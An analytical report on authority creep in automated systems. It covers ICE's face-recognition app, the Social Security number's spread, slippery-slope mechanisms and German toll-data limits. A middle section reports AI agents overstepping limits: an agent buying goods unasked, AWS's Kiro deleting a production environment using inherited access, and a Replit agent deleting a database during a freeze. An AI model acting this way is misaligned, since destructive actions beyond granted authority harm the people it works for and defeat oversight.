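# How the authority given to AI systems grows step by step, and which limits have held

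## What creeping authority is, and how to tell whether a limit held

Authority creep occurs when an automated system is gradually allowed to do more without a person deciding. People accept each step separately, and the total can end up well beyond anything they approved at the start. This report covers databases and surveillance powers as well as artificial intelligence, because older and simpler systems have left a longer record. It also covers the limits that legislators, companies and engineers set on this growth, such as expiry dates, access controls and written policies.

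A face-matching service at the United States border grew this way in a few years. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the Traveler Verification Service, which compares a traveller's face with photographs on file. In 2021 CBP used face recognition at many air, land and sea ports of entry to check travellers and certain noncitizens waiting to come in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology for Certain Traveler and Noncitizen Identity Verification* (2021). By February 2025 a phone app called Mobile Fortify also used the service, according to a government privacy document from that month, summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Both CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, use the app. An agent photographs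 someone, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service. If there is no match, the agent can capture fingerprints to search a different database.

The app's results then took on more weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement carried by Common Dreams that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they told him an officer could ignore even a birth certificate if the app indicated that its holder was not a citizen. Meanwhile, 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reported, based on a CBP official's testimony, that the app had returned two different wrong names for one detained woman in Oregon. In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported a plan to give possibly more than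 a thousand agencies a face recognition app for checking immigration status.

### The ladder of delegated authority

Delegated authority is whatever a system may do without a person deciding. A ladder with four rungs can represent it: the system sees data, recommends, decides, acts. Engineers have long used similar schemes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine can gather data with no human involvement and still leave every action to a person. The ladder omits some of that detail but is enough for following one system over time.

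Formally, Mobile Fortify has little authority. It returns a name and a status, and an officer makes the arrest. But if Thompson's account is right, an officer who sees a match has little left to decide, and the app has moved from recommending towards deciding without any change to its software.

Authority can grow in four ways, and the border system's grew in all of them. The system gained a new purpose when agents began using it to identify people away from the border queue, and new data when they added those people's photographs and fingerprints. It lost a human check when a birth certificate stopped counting against a match. This kind of scanning will reach more people if a thousand more agencies can do it. Only the loss of a human check moves a system up the ladder, so a system can stay on the same rung for years and still gain a great deal of power in the other three ways.

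The starting point for measuring creeping authority is the system's remit, meaning the tasks, data and powers it had when someone approved it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is a theoretical paper on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. It uses the word "mandate" for much the same thing as remit, and lists several ways an agent's behaviour can depart from its mandate. The agent may misread the mandate, learn things that alter it in unauthorised ways, or act where nobody can adequately observe. Its authority may also expand beyond the intended scope, which is the kind of departure this section covers.

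### Creep or innovation

The established term in this area is function creep, which means that a system or its data comes to serve purposes beyond the original one. Hundreds of publications use the term every year, yet Koops (2021), a law scholar, found in *The concept of function creep* that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Systems acquire new uses all the time, and people often welcome them, so Koops started by asking why authors call some of these expansions "creep" and others "innovation".

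Koops defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". The change is transformative because it is a change in kind, and imperceptible because it looks like more of the same. People could reasonably dispute such a change, but they have no occasion to because nobody presents it as one. Koops argues that creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as transformative and so as needing discussion. Someone who calls a change creep is therefore arguing that it was a change in kind and asking for the debate that did not take place.

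The border example fits this definition. Sending a photograph taken by an agent to the Traveler Verification Service is technically one more query to an existing system, but politically it extends a check on people who have presented themselves at a border to anyone an agent meets. A huge expansion that a parliament openly debates and passes is therefore not creep, however unwise it may be.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that the word "creep" makes a routine event sound like an anomaly. Kornweitz argues that developers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so expansion is their "modus operandi". Mark Andrejevic had made a related point in the book *Infoglut*, in a passage that the blog post *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (2015) reproduces. Andrejevic concluded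 that repurposing is "all but irresistible" because the techniques that estimate credit risk and detect fraud can also track terrorists.

Kornweitz also doubts the usual remedies. Koops recommends that operators regularly assess what a system does and, where its functions have crept, justify the change or soften it. That works if the operators mean well and control the system. European data protection law has a firmer rule, purpose limitation, which bars organisations from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. But what counts as incompatible is often unclear, and police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the rule.

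In one of Kornweitz's cases, there was no technical change, and the danger came from a use of data that people could imagine. The UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company with ties to US intelligence, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government because they might now look like suppliers of data to American agencies. The Programme maintained that Palantir had no access to the personal data.

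The disagreement is narrower than it appears in the essay. Koops's definition doesn't require creep to be rare, since a change can be both routine and unacknowledged. Kornweitz has the better case on remedies. If reuse is normal, a limit that relies on everyone remaining content with the original purpose will last only until somebody has a good reason to drop it. The Syrian case is a real harm, but it isn't authority creep because nobody's delegated authority grew.

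The two concepts also differ in other ways. A system that keeps its purpose and data but loses its human reviewer has undergone authority creep. And some repurposing adds no authority. Kornweitz's own example is the work of Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who re-examined an algorithm that hospitals used for health risk scores and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending as a measure of need.

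### Authority that people grant and authority that systems take

In the cases so far, people granted the authority, even if they did not notice how much. An AI agent can also take authority by doing more than anyone allowed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into twelve overlapping kinds of failure, two of which roughly match this distinction. In a "boundary violation", the agent reaches further or does more than the user asked. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In an "overextension of delegated authority", a permission that a user gave for one purpose gradually extends to other activities.

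The researchers counted 261 boundary violations and 44 overextensions. These counts aren't good evidence that agents mostly take authority, because the incidents come from two public repositories that draw on media reports, and a surprise purchase is more newsworthy than a permission nobody withdrew. The boundary violation category is also loosely defined. In 170 of the 261 cases the user was involved at every step, and one of them concerns an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she had asked for a more professional headshot.

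Some incidents involve both granted and taken authority. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, assigned the company's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally required. It chose to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for roughly thirteen hours. People had granted the access, but the agent made the decision to delete. Wang and colleagues class the case as overextension, because Kiro received the engineer's place in the approval process along with the permissions. The distinction still matters for remedies, because limits on granted authority have to restrain people who want to grant more, while limits on taken authority have to restrain the system.

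### Precommitment, sunset clauses and written boundaries

A precommitment device is an arrangement someone makes now to prevent, delay or penalize a later choice. The political theorist Jon Elster built the modern account of it on the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears. According to *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter of Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound*, people precommit to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and the tendency to abandon a plan when the time comes to act on it. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or keep themselves from learning that the options exist.

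In an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster set stricter conditions. The act of binding must start a causal process in the outside world, so a firm resolution does not count. It must also be easier to bind oneself beforehand than to resist temptation later. An agency that deletes its records every night has bound itself in this sense, while one that keeps them and promises not to search them has only made a resolution. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional view, in which a decision made calmly prevents later ones made in passion.

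Many writers have described constitutions in the same terms. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to disregard even a royal command if it breaks established law. Elster had come close to this view in 1979 but gave it up in 2000. He now thought that constitutions may bind other people rather than those who write them. A person has a part that plans for the long run and can restrain the rest, but no group in a society has an inherent claim to play that part. Constitutions may also fail to bind anyone, because almost nothing outside a society can hold it to them. Even an international body with powers of enforcement can only make the consequences of a breach worse.

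Most limits on automated systems share this weakness. A parliament binds later ministers and police chiefs, and a company's founders bind managers they have never met. Those successors did not choose the limit and may have decent reasons to want it removed. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on Elster's argument, replies that people often have commitments they did not choose, so binding others is not a defect. That may be right about what a commitment is, but it does not make the successors less eager to escape the limit.

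A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the effect of inaction, since an ordinary law continues if the legislature does nothing. A grandfather clause partly undoes this by letting existing orders or permissions continue after the rule behind them has ended.

A written boundary is a limit stated in a law, contract, policy or instruction, whether or not anything enforces it. Examples include purpose limitation and a line in an agent's prompt. A prohibition in a prompt is weak because, as Wang and colleagues observe, the agent receives it through the same channel as every other instruction and weighs it against them. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. A technical boundary is built into the system, for example by withholding access or deleting data, so it can't be crossed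 just by deciding to.

Technical designs can still depend on written limits. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity scheme for AI agents in China, acknowledges that a power to trace agents in cases of serious crime might spread to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring a legal process helps only while the list of legal grounds for tracing stays narrow, and no protocol can stop a legislature from adding to it.

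### When a limit has held

A limit held if someone with power wanted to cross it and either could not or could do so only through the public procedure the limit prescribed. It gave way if someone crossed it any other way or quietly reinterpreted it, and otherwise it is untested.

The last category is there because obedience is easy to overcount. In *Is legality political?*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer separates complying with a law from merely conforming to it. He reports that he does not eat human flesh and still would not if legislators repealed the laws against cannibalism, so those laws have no effect on what he eats. In the same way, a ban on something that no operator has yet wanted to do may never have been broken and still be unable to stop an operator who wanted to break it.

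This report counts a limit as "held" if it was openly repealed, even though the limit is gone afterwards. Koops's complaint against creep is that a change of kind escapes discussion, and a limit that forces the discussion has served that purpose. The drawback of this choice is that a limit can hold while authority grows. For example, a sunset clause stays intact when a legislature renews a surveillance power at every expiry date, but the surveillance continues.

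The test also depends on evidence that is available for some limits but not others. A limit will look untested if it is so strong that nobody challenges it, or if somebody has crossed it in secret and nobody has found out yet.

Five questions about a limit's construction help to explain why it held or gave way.

1. Who can change it? Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him. If the people under a limit can rewrite it themselves, it lasts as long as they agree with it.

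2. What happens if nobody acts? Under a sunset clause, delay ends the power. Under most other arrangements delay preserves it, and anyone who wants the power back in its box has to win a vote or a lawsuit.

3. Does anything besides words enforce it? James Madison doubted that "parchment barriers" would contain the powerful, and *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what a political community has in place of Ulysses's ropes. For an automated system the ropes might be data that no longer exist, credentials the system lacks, or a court with the power to stop it.

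4. Who finds out when someone crosses it? The identity scheme in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* relies on institutions meant to make creep detectable and reversible, because its technical layer cannot prevent it. If only the party in breach can see the breach, even a severe penalty may never apply.

5. What does crossing it cost? Schauer (2010), in *When and How (If at All) Does Law Constrain Official Action?*, offers the hypothesis that officials rarely obey a law just because it is the law, and that voters rarely punish them for illegal acts that carry no sanction when they like the result. In the University of Virginia School of Law's *Faculty Q&A* he drew the consequence that sanctions and coercion may matter more to law than some people think. He put the hypothesis forward to prompt empirical work, and it concerns officials, not companies. If it is even roughly right, though,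 respect for the rule will seldom be enough, and the cost has to come from a fine, a lost case or a lost contract.

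## Why each step looks justified: the mechanisms, with the US Social Security number as the example

In 1936 the US government began assigning workers a nine-digit Social Security number solely to record their earnings and calculate their pensions. By the end of 2008 it had issued over 450 million of them, and tax officials, banks, hospitals and the armed forces used them to keep track of people. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history published in the Social Security Administration's bulletin, calls the number an "unofficial national identifier".

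The Social Security number gained purposes, linked more data and covered more people. It didn't grow in the fourth way, by moving up the ladder of delegated authority, because a number doesn't recommend or decide anything. Most of the steps in its expansion had a sensible reason.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) replaces the metaphor with an account of how one decision helps bring about another. Volokh, a law professor, defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later make decision B, which you oppose. A does not have to logically imply B, and even if there is a sound distinction between them, other people may not respect it. Most of his examples are hypothetical, and he says that none of the mechanisms works automatically. The history of the Social Security number records dates and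 rules more often than motives, so matching a step to a mechanism involves some guesswork.

### How one step makes the next one easier

A first step can make the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Under plan A, the police reuse the tapes every day and have no face recognition. Under plan B, they keep the tapes permanently and add face recognition. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want A and nothing more, and 60% want B, but 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against any cameras because of the cost. B would then fail with 42% in a direct vote, while A would pass with 56%. A few years later, the cameras have been paid for, so the cost objection is gone and B passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The border system in the previous section had a similar advantage, because the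 face-matching service already existed when someone wanted to put it on a phone.

Experience and legal powers can make a later step easier, just as equipment can. A government that has run a small programme knows how to run a large one. A register of gun owners might give the police probable cause to search those owners' homes if a later law banned the guns.

Volokh cites the Social Security number as a real case, following the privacy scholar Peter Swire. In September 1936 the bureau responsible for issuing the numbers had only 164 employees, so it enlisted the Post Office, which had 45,000 branches. By the following summer the two had issued about 35 million numbers at a cost of $5.7 million. Any other agency that needed to tell people apart could now avoid most of that work by using the same numbers. In 1943 an executive order told federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever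 they set up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals.

Agencies were slow to follow the order. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number*, they rushed to adopt the number when computers came into use in the 1960s. The Civil Service Commission adopted it for federal employees in 1961, the tax authorities began using it in 1962, and the Veterans Administration and the Department of Defense followed later that decade. That timing fits the cost-lowering explanation well, since agencies had formal permission for almost twenty years before they had a strong practical reason to use it.

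A second step may also look necessary because people are evading the first. Volokh calls this an enforcement need slope and admits that he once overlooked one. He had written a newspaper article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with hats and sunglasses, and that the obvious response would be to fine the car's owner regardless of who was driving. Many people would think that unfair if it were proposed first, but they might accept it after seeing drivers escape fines.

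The tax uses of the number look like this kind of slope. A tax authority that matches records by number has a reason to close each remaining gap. In 1970 Congress required banks to obtain the number of every customer, and in 1983 it required one for every interest-bearing account. From 1984 anyone paying alimony had to give the tax authorities the recipient's number. A 1986 law required parents to supply numbers for dependants over the age of five. A 1988 law extended this to dependants aged two or older, and a 1990 law to those aged one or older.

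Enforcement also changed how the number was issued. At first the government gave one to anybody who filled in the form, without asking for proof. That was good enough for recording wages but not for deciding who could work or claim benefits, so in the 1970s the Social Security Administration began to require proof of age, identity and citizenship. The checks were a reasonable answer to fraud, but they also made the number a more useful identifier, and so more attractive to the next agency that wanted one.

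An equality slope begins when a limited measure seems unfair to the people outside it. In Volokh's example, some voters would prefer no school vouchers, but if vouchers exist, they want them to cover all private schools, including religious ones. Once a state adopts vouchers that exclude religious schools, these voters support extending them. Something similar happened to the Social Security number within months. The original programme left out about 40% of workers, including farm workers, domestic servants and the self-employed, and the government at first gave numbers only to people in covered jobs. But some employers preferred to hire people who already had a number, and state unemployment agencies had begun to use it too. The government then started issuing numbers to anyone who applied. Refusing would have penalised people for lacking a number they weren't allowed to have, so it's hard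 to see what else the government should have done.

In an attitude-altering slope, people's opinions do change. Few people have a worked-out view on police searches or dangerous drugs, so they treat existing law as evidence of what is right. Volokh thinks this shortcut is often reasonable, and that people are most likely to use it when the subject is complicated and they trust the institution that made the law. His main example is a Supreme Court ruling that police did not need a warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use after the attacks of September 2001, the two sides argued about whether web addresses were like telephone numbers, and hardly anyone asked whether the ruling had been right. The Court had reasoned partly that callers know the telephone company records the numbers they dial. Volokh argues that this reason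 did not apply to the internet, but by then people were no longer discussing it.

A step can also change what counts as moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, shoppers choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one split evenly. When the researchers added an expensive model, shoppers chose the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Policies may work the same way. Once one proposal becomes law, the next one, which used to look extreme, may become the middle option.

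The Social Security number became normal in roughly this way. In 1936 and 1937 officials had to reassure worried workers that their details would stay confidential, and the Social Security Board pledged this in its first regulation. In 1987 the government began a trial that let parents request a number while registering a birth. By 2009 more than 90% of parents did so. Most of them probably did not see it as a decision about surveillance, and they had little reason to, since they needed the number to claim a child on their taxes.

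The last of these mechanisms, which Volokh calls small change tolerance, works without anyone changing their mind. Voters have limited time and spend it on large questions, and journalists would rather cover a new policy than another extension of an old one. Legislators who fight every minor bill also risk looking like fanatics. A determined group can therefore win a series of small changes that would have failed as a single package.

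A table in *The Story of the Social Security Number* lists new uses or requirements for the number in 25 separate years between 1943 and 1997. They covered, for example, buyers of one series of savings bonds in 1964 and another in 1973, families applying for school lunches in 1981, blood donors in 1988 and jury selection in 1994. A national campaign against any one of these is hard to imagine.

### How two majorities can produce a result that a majority rejects

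Some of these slopes depend on a quirk of voting. Suppose a legislature with three equal blocs can choose no numbering system, a narrow system (A) for pensions only, or a broad system (B) that every agency may use.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | B | A | None |
| Moderates | A | None | B |
| Sceptics | None | B | A |

The sceptics' ranking reflects a common attitude. They think a numbering system is a waste of money, but that if the government insists on buying one, it should at least get full use out of it.

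The legislature first votes on whether to introduce A. The enthusiasts and the moderates both prefer A to nothing, so it passes by two blocs to one. Later somebody proposes replacing A with B. The enthusiasts and the sceptics vote for the change, so B also passes by two to one. If the legislature had instead voted between B and no system, the moderates and the sceptics would have defeated B. By voting for A, the moderates made it possible for B, the outcome they most wanted to avoid, to pass.

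With these rankings, a third vote could abolish B and return everyone to the start, and the sequence could then repeat. This usually doesn't happen, for several reasons. The sceptics objected mainly to the expense, and that money has already been spent. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, add that reversing a policy is often costly in itself. Legislatures also tend to need more than a bare majority to change anything. In an example from Volokh, any change needs 55% of the vote. Harsh enforcement of a drug ban gets only 50% if proposed directly, but a mild ban passes with 60%, and harsh enforcement then passes with 60%. A motion to return to no ban gets 50% and fails. The slide depends on a group with 20% of the votes, who dislike the ban but dislike seeing people flout it even more.

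The blocs don't have to be equal in size. Rizzo and Whitman use the same three rankings with 2% of voters as enthusiasts, 49% as moderates and 49% as sceptics. Each step still passes with 51% of the vote, but 98% of voters like the final result less than the situation they started from.

These numbers are invented and show only that such a slide is possible. If everyone who wants neither A nor B prefers A to B, and everyone who wants B prefers A to nothing, moderates who hold the deciding votes can bring in A and then defend it. An opponent of B therefore needs to know how many people like A least.

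Moderates who fear a slide from A to B have options besides voting against A. They can ask for a constitutional bar on B, which Volokh points out may make modest measures easier to pass because their opponents have less to fear. They can also make B expensive. In the street camera example, the city could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. This technical boundary restores the cost that the first step would otherwise remove. A promise in the original law to go no further is weaker, since a later legislature can repeal it, though Volokh thinks it may still carry some moral or political weight.

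### Arguments as precedents, and baselines that move

Officials and judges generally have to give reasons for their decisions, so Rizzo and Whitman describe slippery slopes in law and policy as "slopes of arguments", in which accepting one justification makes it easier to accept another. Even a decision with little practical importance can matter if the reasoning behind it applies far beyond that case.

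They illustrate this with a scale from one, the clearest case for taking some action, to zero, the clearest case against it. Suppose officials treat two cases as similar if the cases lie less than 0.1 apart. They act in a case at 0.95, so they also act in a similar case at 0.9, and then in another at 0.85. Seventeen steps after the first decision, they are acting at 0.1, in a case practically indistinguishable from the clearest case against acting. Each comparison was correct, but the officials wrongly assumed that if one case resembles a second, and the second resembles a third, the first must resemble the third. Had they started from the other end of the scale, the same reasoning would have led them to do nothing in cases that plainly called for action.

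Precedents can also protect the people who rely on them. Rizzo and Whitman imagine judges who would like to make compassionate exceptions to a harsh rule but worry about their reputations. The boldest judge makes the first exception. Slightly less bold judges can then cite that ruling, and more cautious judges can cite theirs. Eventually most judges may think the exceptions have gone too far, even though each still prefers to grant one in the case before them. The same could happen among managers deciding whether to waive a safety review.

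In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift at NASA. The space shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber O-rings, and the design assumed that hot gas would not erode them. When engineers found erosion after an early flight, they analysed it and concluded that there was still a safe margin, and the flights continued. As more flights succeeded, the engineers came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning. In January 1986 a joint failed after a launch in unusually cold weather, and the seven people aboard Challenger died. Vaughan called the process normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved were, for the most part, not knowingly breaking rules. They documented the problem and followed the organisation's procedures for accepting risk, but the level of risk they considered acceptable had risen.

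A standard can move far through small steps. Suppose an organisation allows any change to a system that adds at most 5% to the risk of the version now in use. If every change uses the full allowance, the risk after 15 changes is 1.05^15, or about 2.08, times the original level, even though the organisation has always obeyed its rule. At one change a month, this takes 15 months.

Now suppose the limit is 5% above the version that the organisation first approved. The total risk can never exceed 1.05 times the original, however many changes there are. A second 5% increase would take it to 1.1025 times the original, so the rule would block it. The two rules are worded almost identically and have the same effect on the first change.

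The fixed rule will block some changes that are worth the extra risk, and somebody has to preserve the original measurement and keep comparing against it. An organisation can still approve a new baseline, but it then has to say that it is accepting more risk, which is the discussion that Koops's definition of function creep is about. Normalization of deviance is harder to guard against in this way, because the engineers' idea of normal changed without anyone proposing a new baseline.

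Rizzo and Whitman dispute the common reply to such arguments, that people can accept a good step now and refuse a bad one later. They answer that the earlier step may have changed the consequences of refusing, and that different people may make the later decision. In *Paternalist Slopes* (Whitman and Rizzo, 2007), they borrow two terms from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A "reasonable" distinction can be defended with a sensible argument, while an "effective" distinction is one that people will actually respect. People may respect an arbitrary line and ignore a well-argued one.

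### What the words "not for identification" did

The distinction printed on the Social Security card, between Social Security purposes and identification, was reasonable but not very effective. The Social Security Administration's *Version History* lists the January 1946 card as the first with the legend "For Social Security Purposes Not For Identification". By then the government had been issuing cards for almost ten years, and the executive order extending the number to other federal agencies was more than two years old.

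The legend was an accurate warning about the card. The card had no photograph, and the government had not checked who the applicant was. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card in its wallets. The sample showed the real number of an executive's secretary, and many buyers adopted the number as their own. In 1943, the peak year, 5,755 people were using it. Accepting a Social Security card as proof of identity was a mistake, and the legend may have kept some people from making it, although nobody seems to have counted how many.

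But the legend was on the card, and most of the growth was in uses of the number, which an agency could enter in its files without ever looking at a card. The legend carried no penalty for doing so and gave the holder no right to refuse. The agency that printed it could also change it. In 1961, the year before the tax authorities began using the number, the wording became "For Social Security and Tax Purposes -- Not For Identification", according to the Social Security Administration. The 1972 version of the card dropped the legend, so if it ever limited how people used the number, that limit did not last.

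Some officials saw the problem. In 1971, a Social Security Administration task force recommended that the agency do nothing to promote the number as an identifier. In 1973, a report from its parent department concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that the Social Security number was unsuitable as one anyway.

Congress then set a legal limit in Section 7 of the Privacy Act of 1974, which made it unlawful for federal, state and local agencies to deny someone a right or benefit for refusing to disclose the number. Agencies that asked for the number also had to explain whether disclosure was mandatory, under what authority they were asking, and how they would use it. But the law had two large exceptions. Agencies could still demand the number if a federal statute required disclosure, or for record systems already operating before 1975 if an earlier statute or regulation had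 required disclosure to verify identity. The second exception, a grandfather clause, protected many of the uses that had caused the concern.

The first exception let Congress add more. Two years later, Congress authorised states to require the number for taxes, driver's licences, vehicle registration and various state programmes. Food stamps, student loans and public housing followed.

Even so, section 7 seems to have changed how the number spread. In the table in *The Story of the Social Security Number*, most entries from the 1960s record an agency adopting or requiring the number, while every entry from 1975 to 1997 records legislation. The shift had begun slightly earlier, with laws in 1970 and 1972, so section 7 may not be the only cause. By this report's test, though, it held to some extent, because anyone who wanted a new compulsory use generally had to go through Congress. But a vote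 in Congress is a poor safeguard when the new use is one clause in a large bill about welfare or tax. Section 7 also left private businesses free to ask for the number.

Because many organisations treated knowledge of the number as evidence of identity, thieves could use it to impersonate people. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that as many as nine million Americans a year had their identities stolen. Congress and the executive later reversed a few steps. In 1999 Congress repealed its recent requirement that driver's licences display the number, and in 2008 a new executive order made the 1943 instruction to federal agencies optional.

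### Sticky slopes, good first steps and learning

A first step sometimes makes the next one harder. The legal scholar Schraub examined cases in which a social movement's victory blocks its further goals (*Sticky Slopes*, 2012; abstract of the final version in *Sticky Slopes on the California Law Review Website*, 2013). Opponents can point to what the movement has already won as a reason to grant nothing more. Schraub also warns that legal actors sometimes use such arguments to hide reasons they would rather not state. His subject is mainly minority rights, but the idea also applies to delegated authority. A police force that has just obtained one database may find it harder to argue that it urgently needs another.

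The Social Security card is a fairly good example of a sticky slope. The number spread widely, but the card never became a proper identity document. In 1996 Congress asked for a prototype of a more secure card, and the agency offered seven options, some with a photograph. It did not have to adopt any of them, and issuing new cards to almost 300 million people would have cost between $5.1 billion and $10.5 billion. That expense helped to keep the card from becoming an identity document, which the legend printed on it could not do. A 2005 law setting standards for state driver's licences then reduced the need for a new card, so a step towards one kind of identity document made another less likely.

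Refusing a first step because of what might follow also means giving up its benefits. Volokh points out that creating a police force carries some risk of a police state, and that societies accept the risk because they need police. Similarly, the government needed the Social Security number because it could not have run a pension system for tens of millions of workers by name alone. A publication from 1937 reported that the Fred Smiths of New York City were so tired of creditors and courts mistaking them for each other that they had formed an organisation to sort out the confusion. Someone who correctly predicted in 1936 that the number would become a national identifier would still have had to suggest another way to pay people the right pension.

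People may also support a later step because they have learned something. In Volokh's example, someone who opposes a broad market in human organs might watch a limited one work well and reasonably change their mind. An opponent could call the same change desensitisation. Volokh suggests supporting the limited market if you have some doubt about your opposition and expect that whatever persuades other people would persuade you too. This is sensible advice for an individual voter, but it doesn't help an outsider judge afterwards whether an institution learned or merely got used to something.

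The Social Security number worked well for recording wages, which was good evidence that it could keep one worker's account separate from another's, but no evidence that a person who recited the number was its owner. An extension that relies on success at the old task, without testing the new one, looks like creep even if everyone involved is sincere.

How well a step seems to have worked also depends on who assesses the results and what they count. Volokh notes that new policies usually have influential backers who want them to succeed, and that benefits are often easier to see than harms. An agency that adopted the Social Security number saved money immediately, while identity theft harmed people years later who had no part in the decision. A fair trial would have required deciding in advance how to measure such harms and what result would stop the expansion.

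The worked examples suggest comparing the proposed system with the original remit as well as with the system now in place. If people who know everything learned so far would still choose the broad system over having none, their support for it probably reflects something they have learned. If they can defend it only as a small addition to what already exists, their case depends mostly on the earlier steps having been taken. Money already spent on those steps should not count in the broad system's favour.

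A learning process should be able to remove a safeguard as well as add one. In 2002 the Social Security Administration began verifying the birth records of US-born applicants aged one or older. In 2008 it stopped checking these records with the offices that held them, except where a document looked altered or questionable. *The Story of the Social Security Number* attributes the change to the results of a study. The agency continued to verify immigration documents when foreign-born people asked to change their recorded date of birth. The 2008 change counts as the loss of a check, one of the four ways authority grows, but the agency had evidence about that particular check and kept it for suspicious documents.

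## Location records that police wanted: German truck tolls and Singapore's contact tracing

Truck tolls and contact tracing both record where people have been, so police investigating a killing have reason to want the records. In Germany, a law has kept police out of the motorway toll records since 2004, as far as is publicly known. In Singapore, ministers promised that contact tracing data would be used only to trace infections, but police already had the power to obtain it and had used that power in a murder inquiry.

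These two cases suggest that a statute restricts police use of data more reliably than a promise does. A third case weakens that conclusion, because police in the German city of Mainz obtained contact data that a statute barred them from using. None of the systems was given more authority to act. Each dispute was about using existing data for a new purpose.

### The toll law and the sentence that parliament added

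Toll Collect runs the satellite-based system that charges heavy trucks for using German motorways. Under the original toll law, it recorded each truck's number plate, its route, the toll paid, and the place and time of payment, according to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service. Officials checking for unpaid tolls could also photograph the vehicle and record the driver's name. Together, these data could show where a truck and its driver had been.

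At first the law allowed the data to be used only for collecting the toll and checking payment. That limit failed before the toll started in January 2005. In August 2003 a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data in a case about a stolen container truck that carried a Toll Collect device. The court read the purpose limit narrowly, in light of the rules on telecommunications data in the code of criminal procedure.

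The federal data protection commissioner then proposed a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence to the law prohibiting any "transfer, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions". Parliament put the same sentence in the section on data from toll checks.

The added sentence mattered because Germany's general data protection law had broad exceptions. Authorities could normally use data only for the purpose for which they had collected them, but the exceptions included prosecuting crimes and administrative offences. Without the added sentence, police might have used that exception to get the toll records. When two German statutes conflict, lawyers apply the more specific one over the more general one, and the later one over the earlier one. The amended toll law was both more specific and later, so police could not use the data protection law or the code of criminal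 procedure to get the records.

### Killings that prompted calls for access

In late 2005 the ban drew public criticism because prosecutors could not use toll data to investigate a truck driver who had killed someone with the truck. The interior minister told the news agency dpa that his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the purpose limit, according to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a statement by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union. The group objected that parliament had approved the legal basis for Toll Collect only on condition that the limit applied.

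In *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, Humanistische Union also opposed access to toll records in another murder case, that of a victim named Anna. Investigators knew only that the killer might be a truck driver, so they would have had to search the records of hundreds or even thousands of drivers and haulage firms that had nothing to do with the crime. The group accepted that every such case was terrible but argued that parliament had to decide on a general rule, which could one day affect everybody.

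Police had a reasonable case for access. The German constitution obliges the state to prosecute crimes, and the right to control one's personal data has limits. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages concluded that the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a murder or a similarly grave crime, but they did not see sufficient evidence of this in the 2005 case. They also noted that no court may interpret a law against its wording and the clear intention of parliament, so a sympathetic judge could not easily repeat what the Gummersbach court had done.

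Their paper nevertheless suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll law into line with the exceptions in general data protection law. This would have gone much further than the killing seemed to require, because the general exception covered administrative offences, including ordinary traffic violations, as well as crimes. Authorities could then have used the toll records to impose routine fines.

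Parliament did not make that change. *Mautdaten* reports that in June 2017 the chair of the conference of German justice ministers again pressed to use toll data in prosecutions. The article's full title describes the idea as unconstitutional and a breach of promise, and the text quotes a warning against rushing such a change when fundamental rights were at stake.

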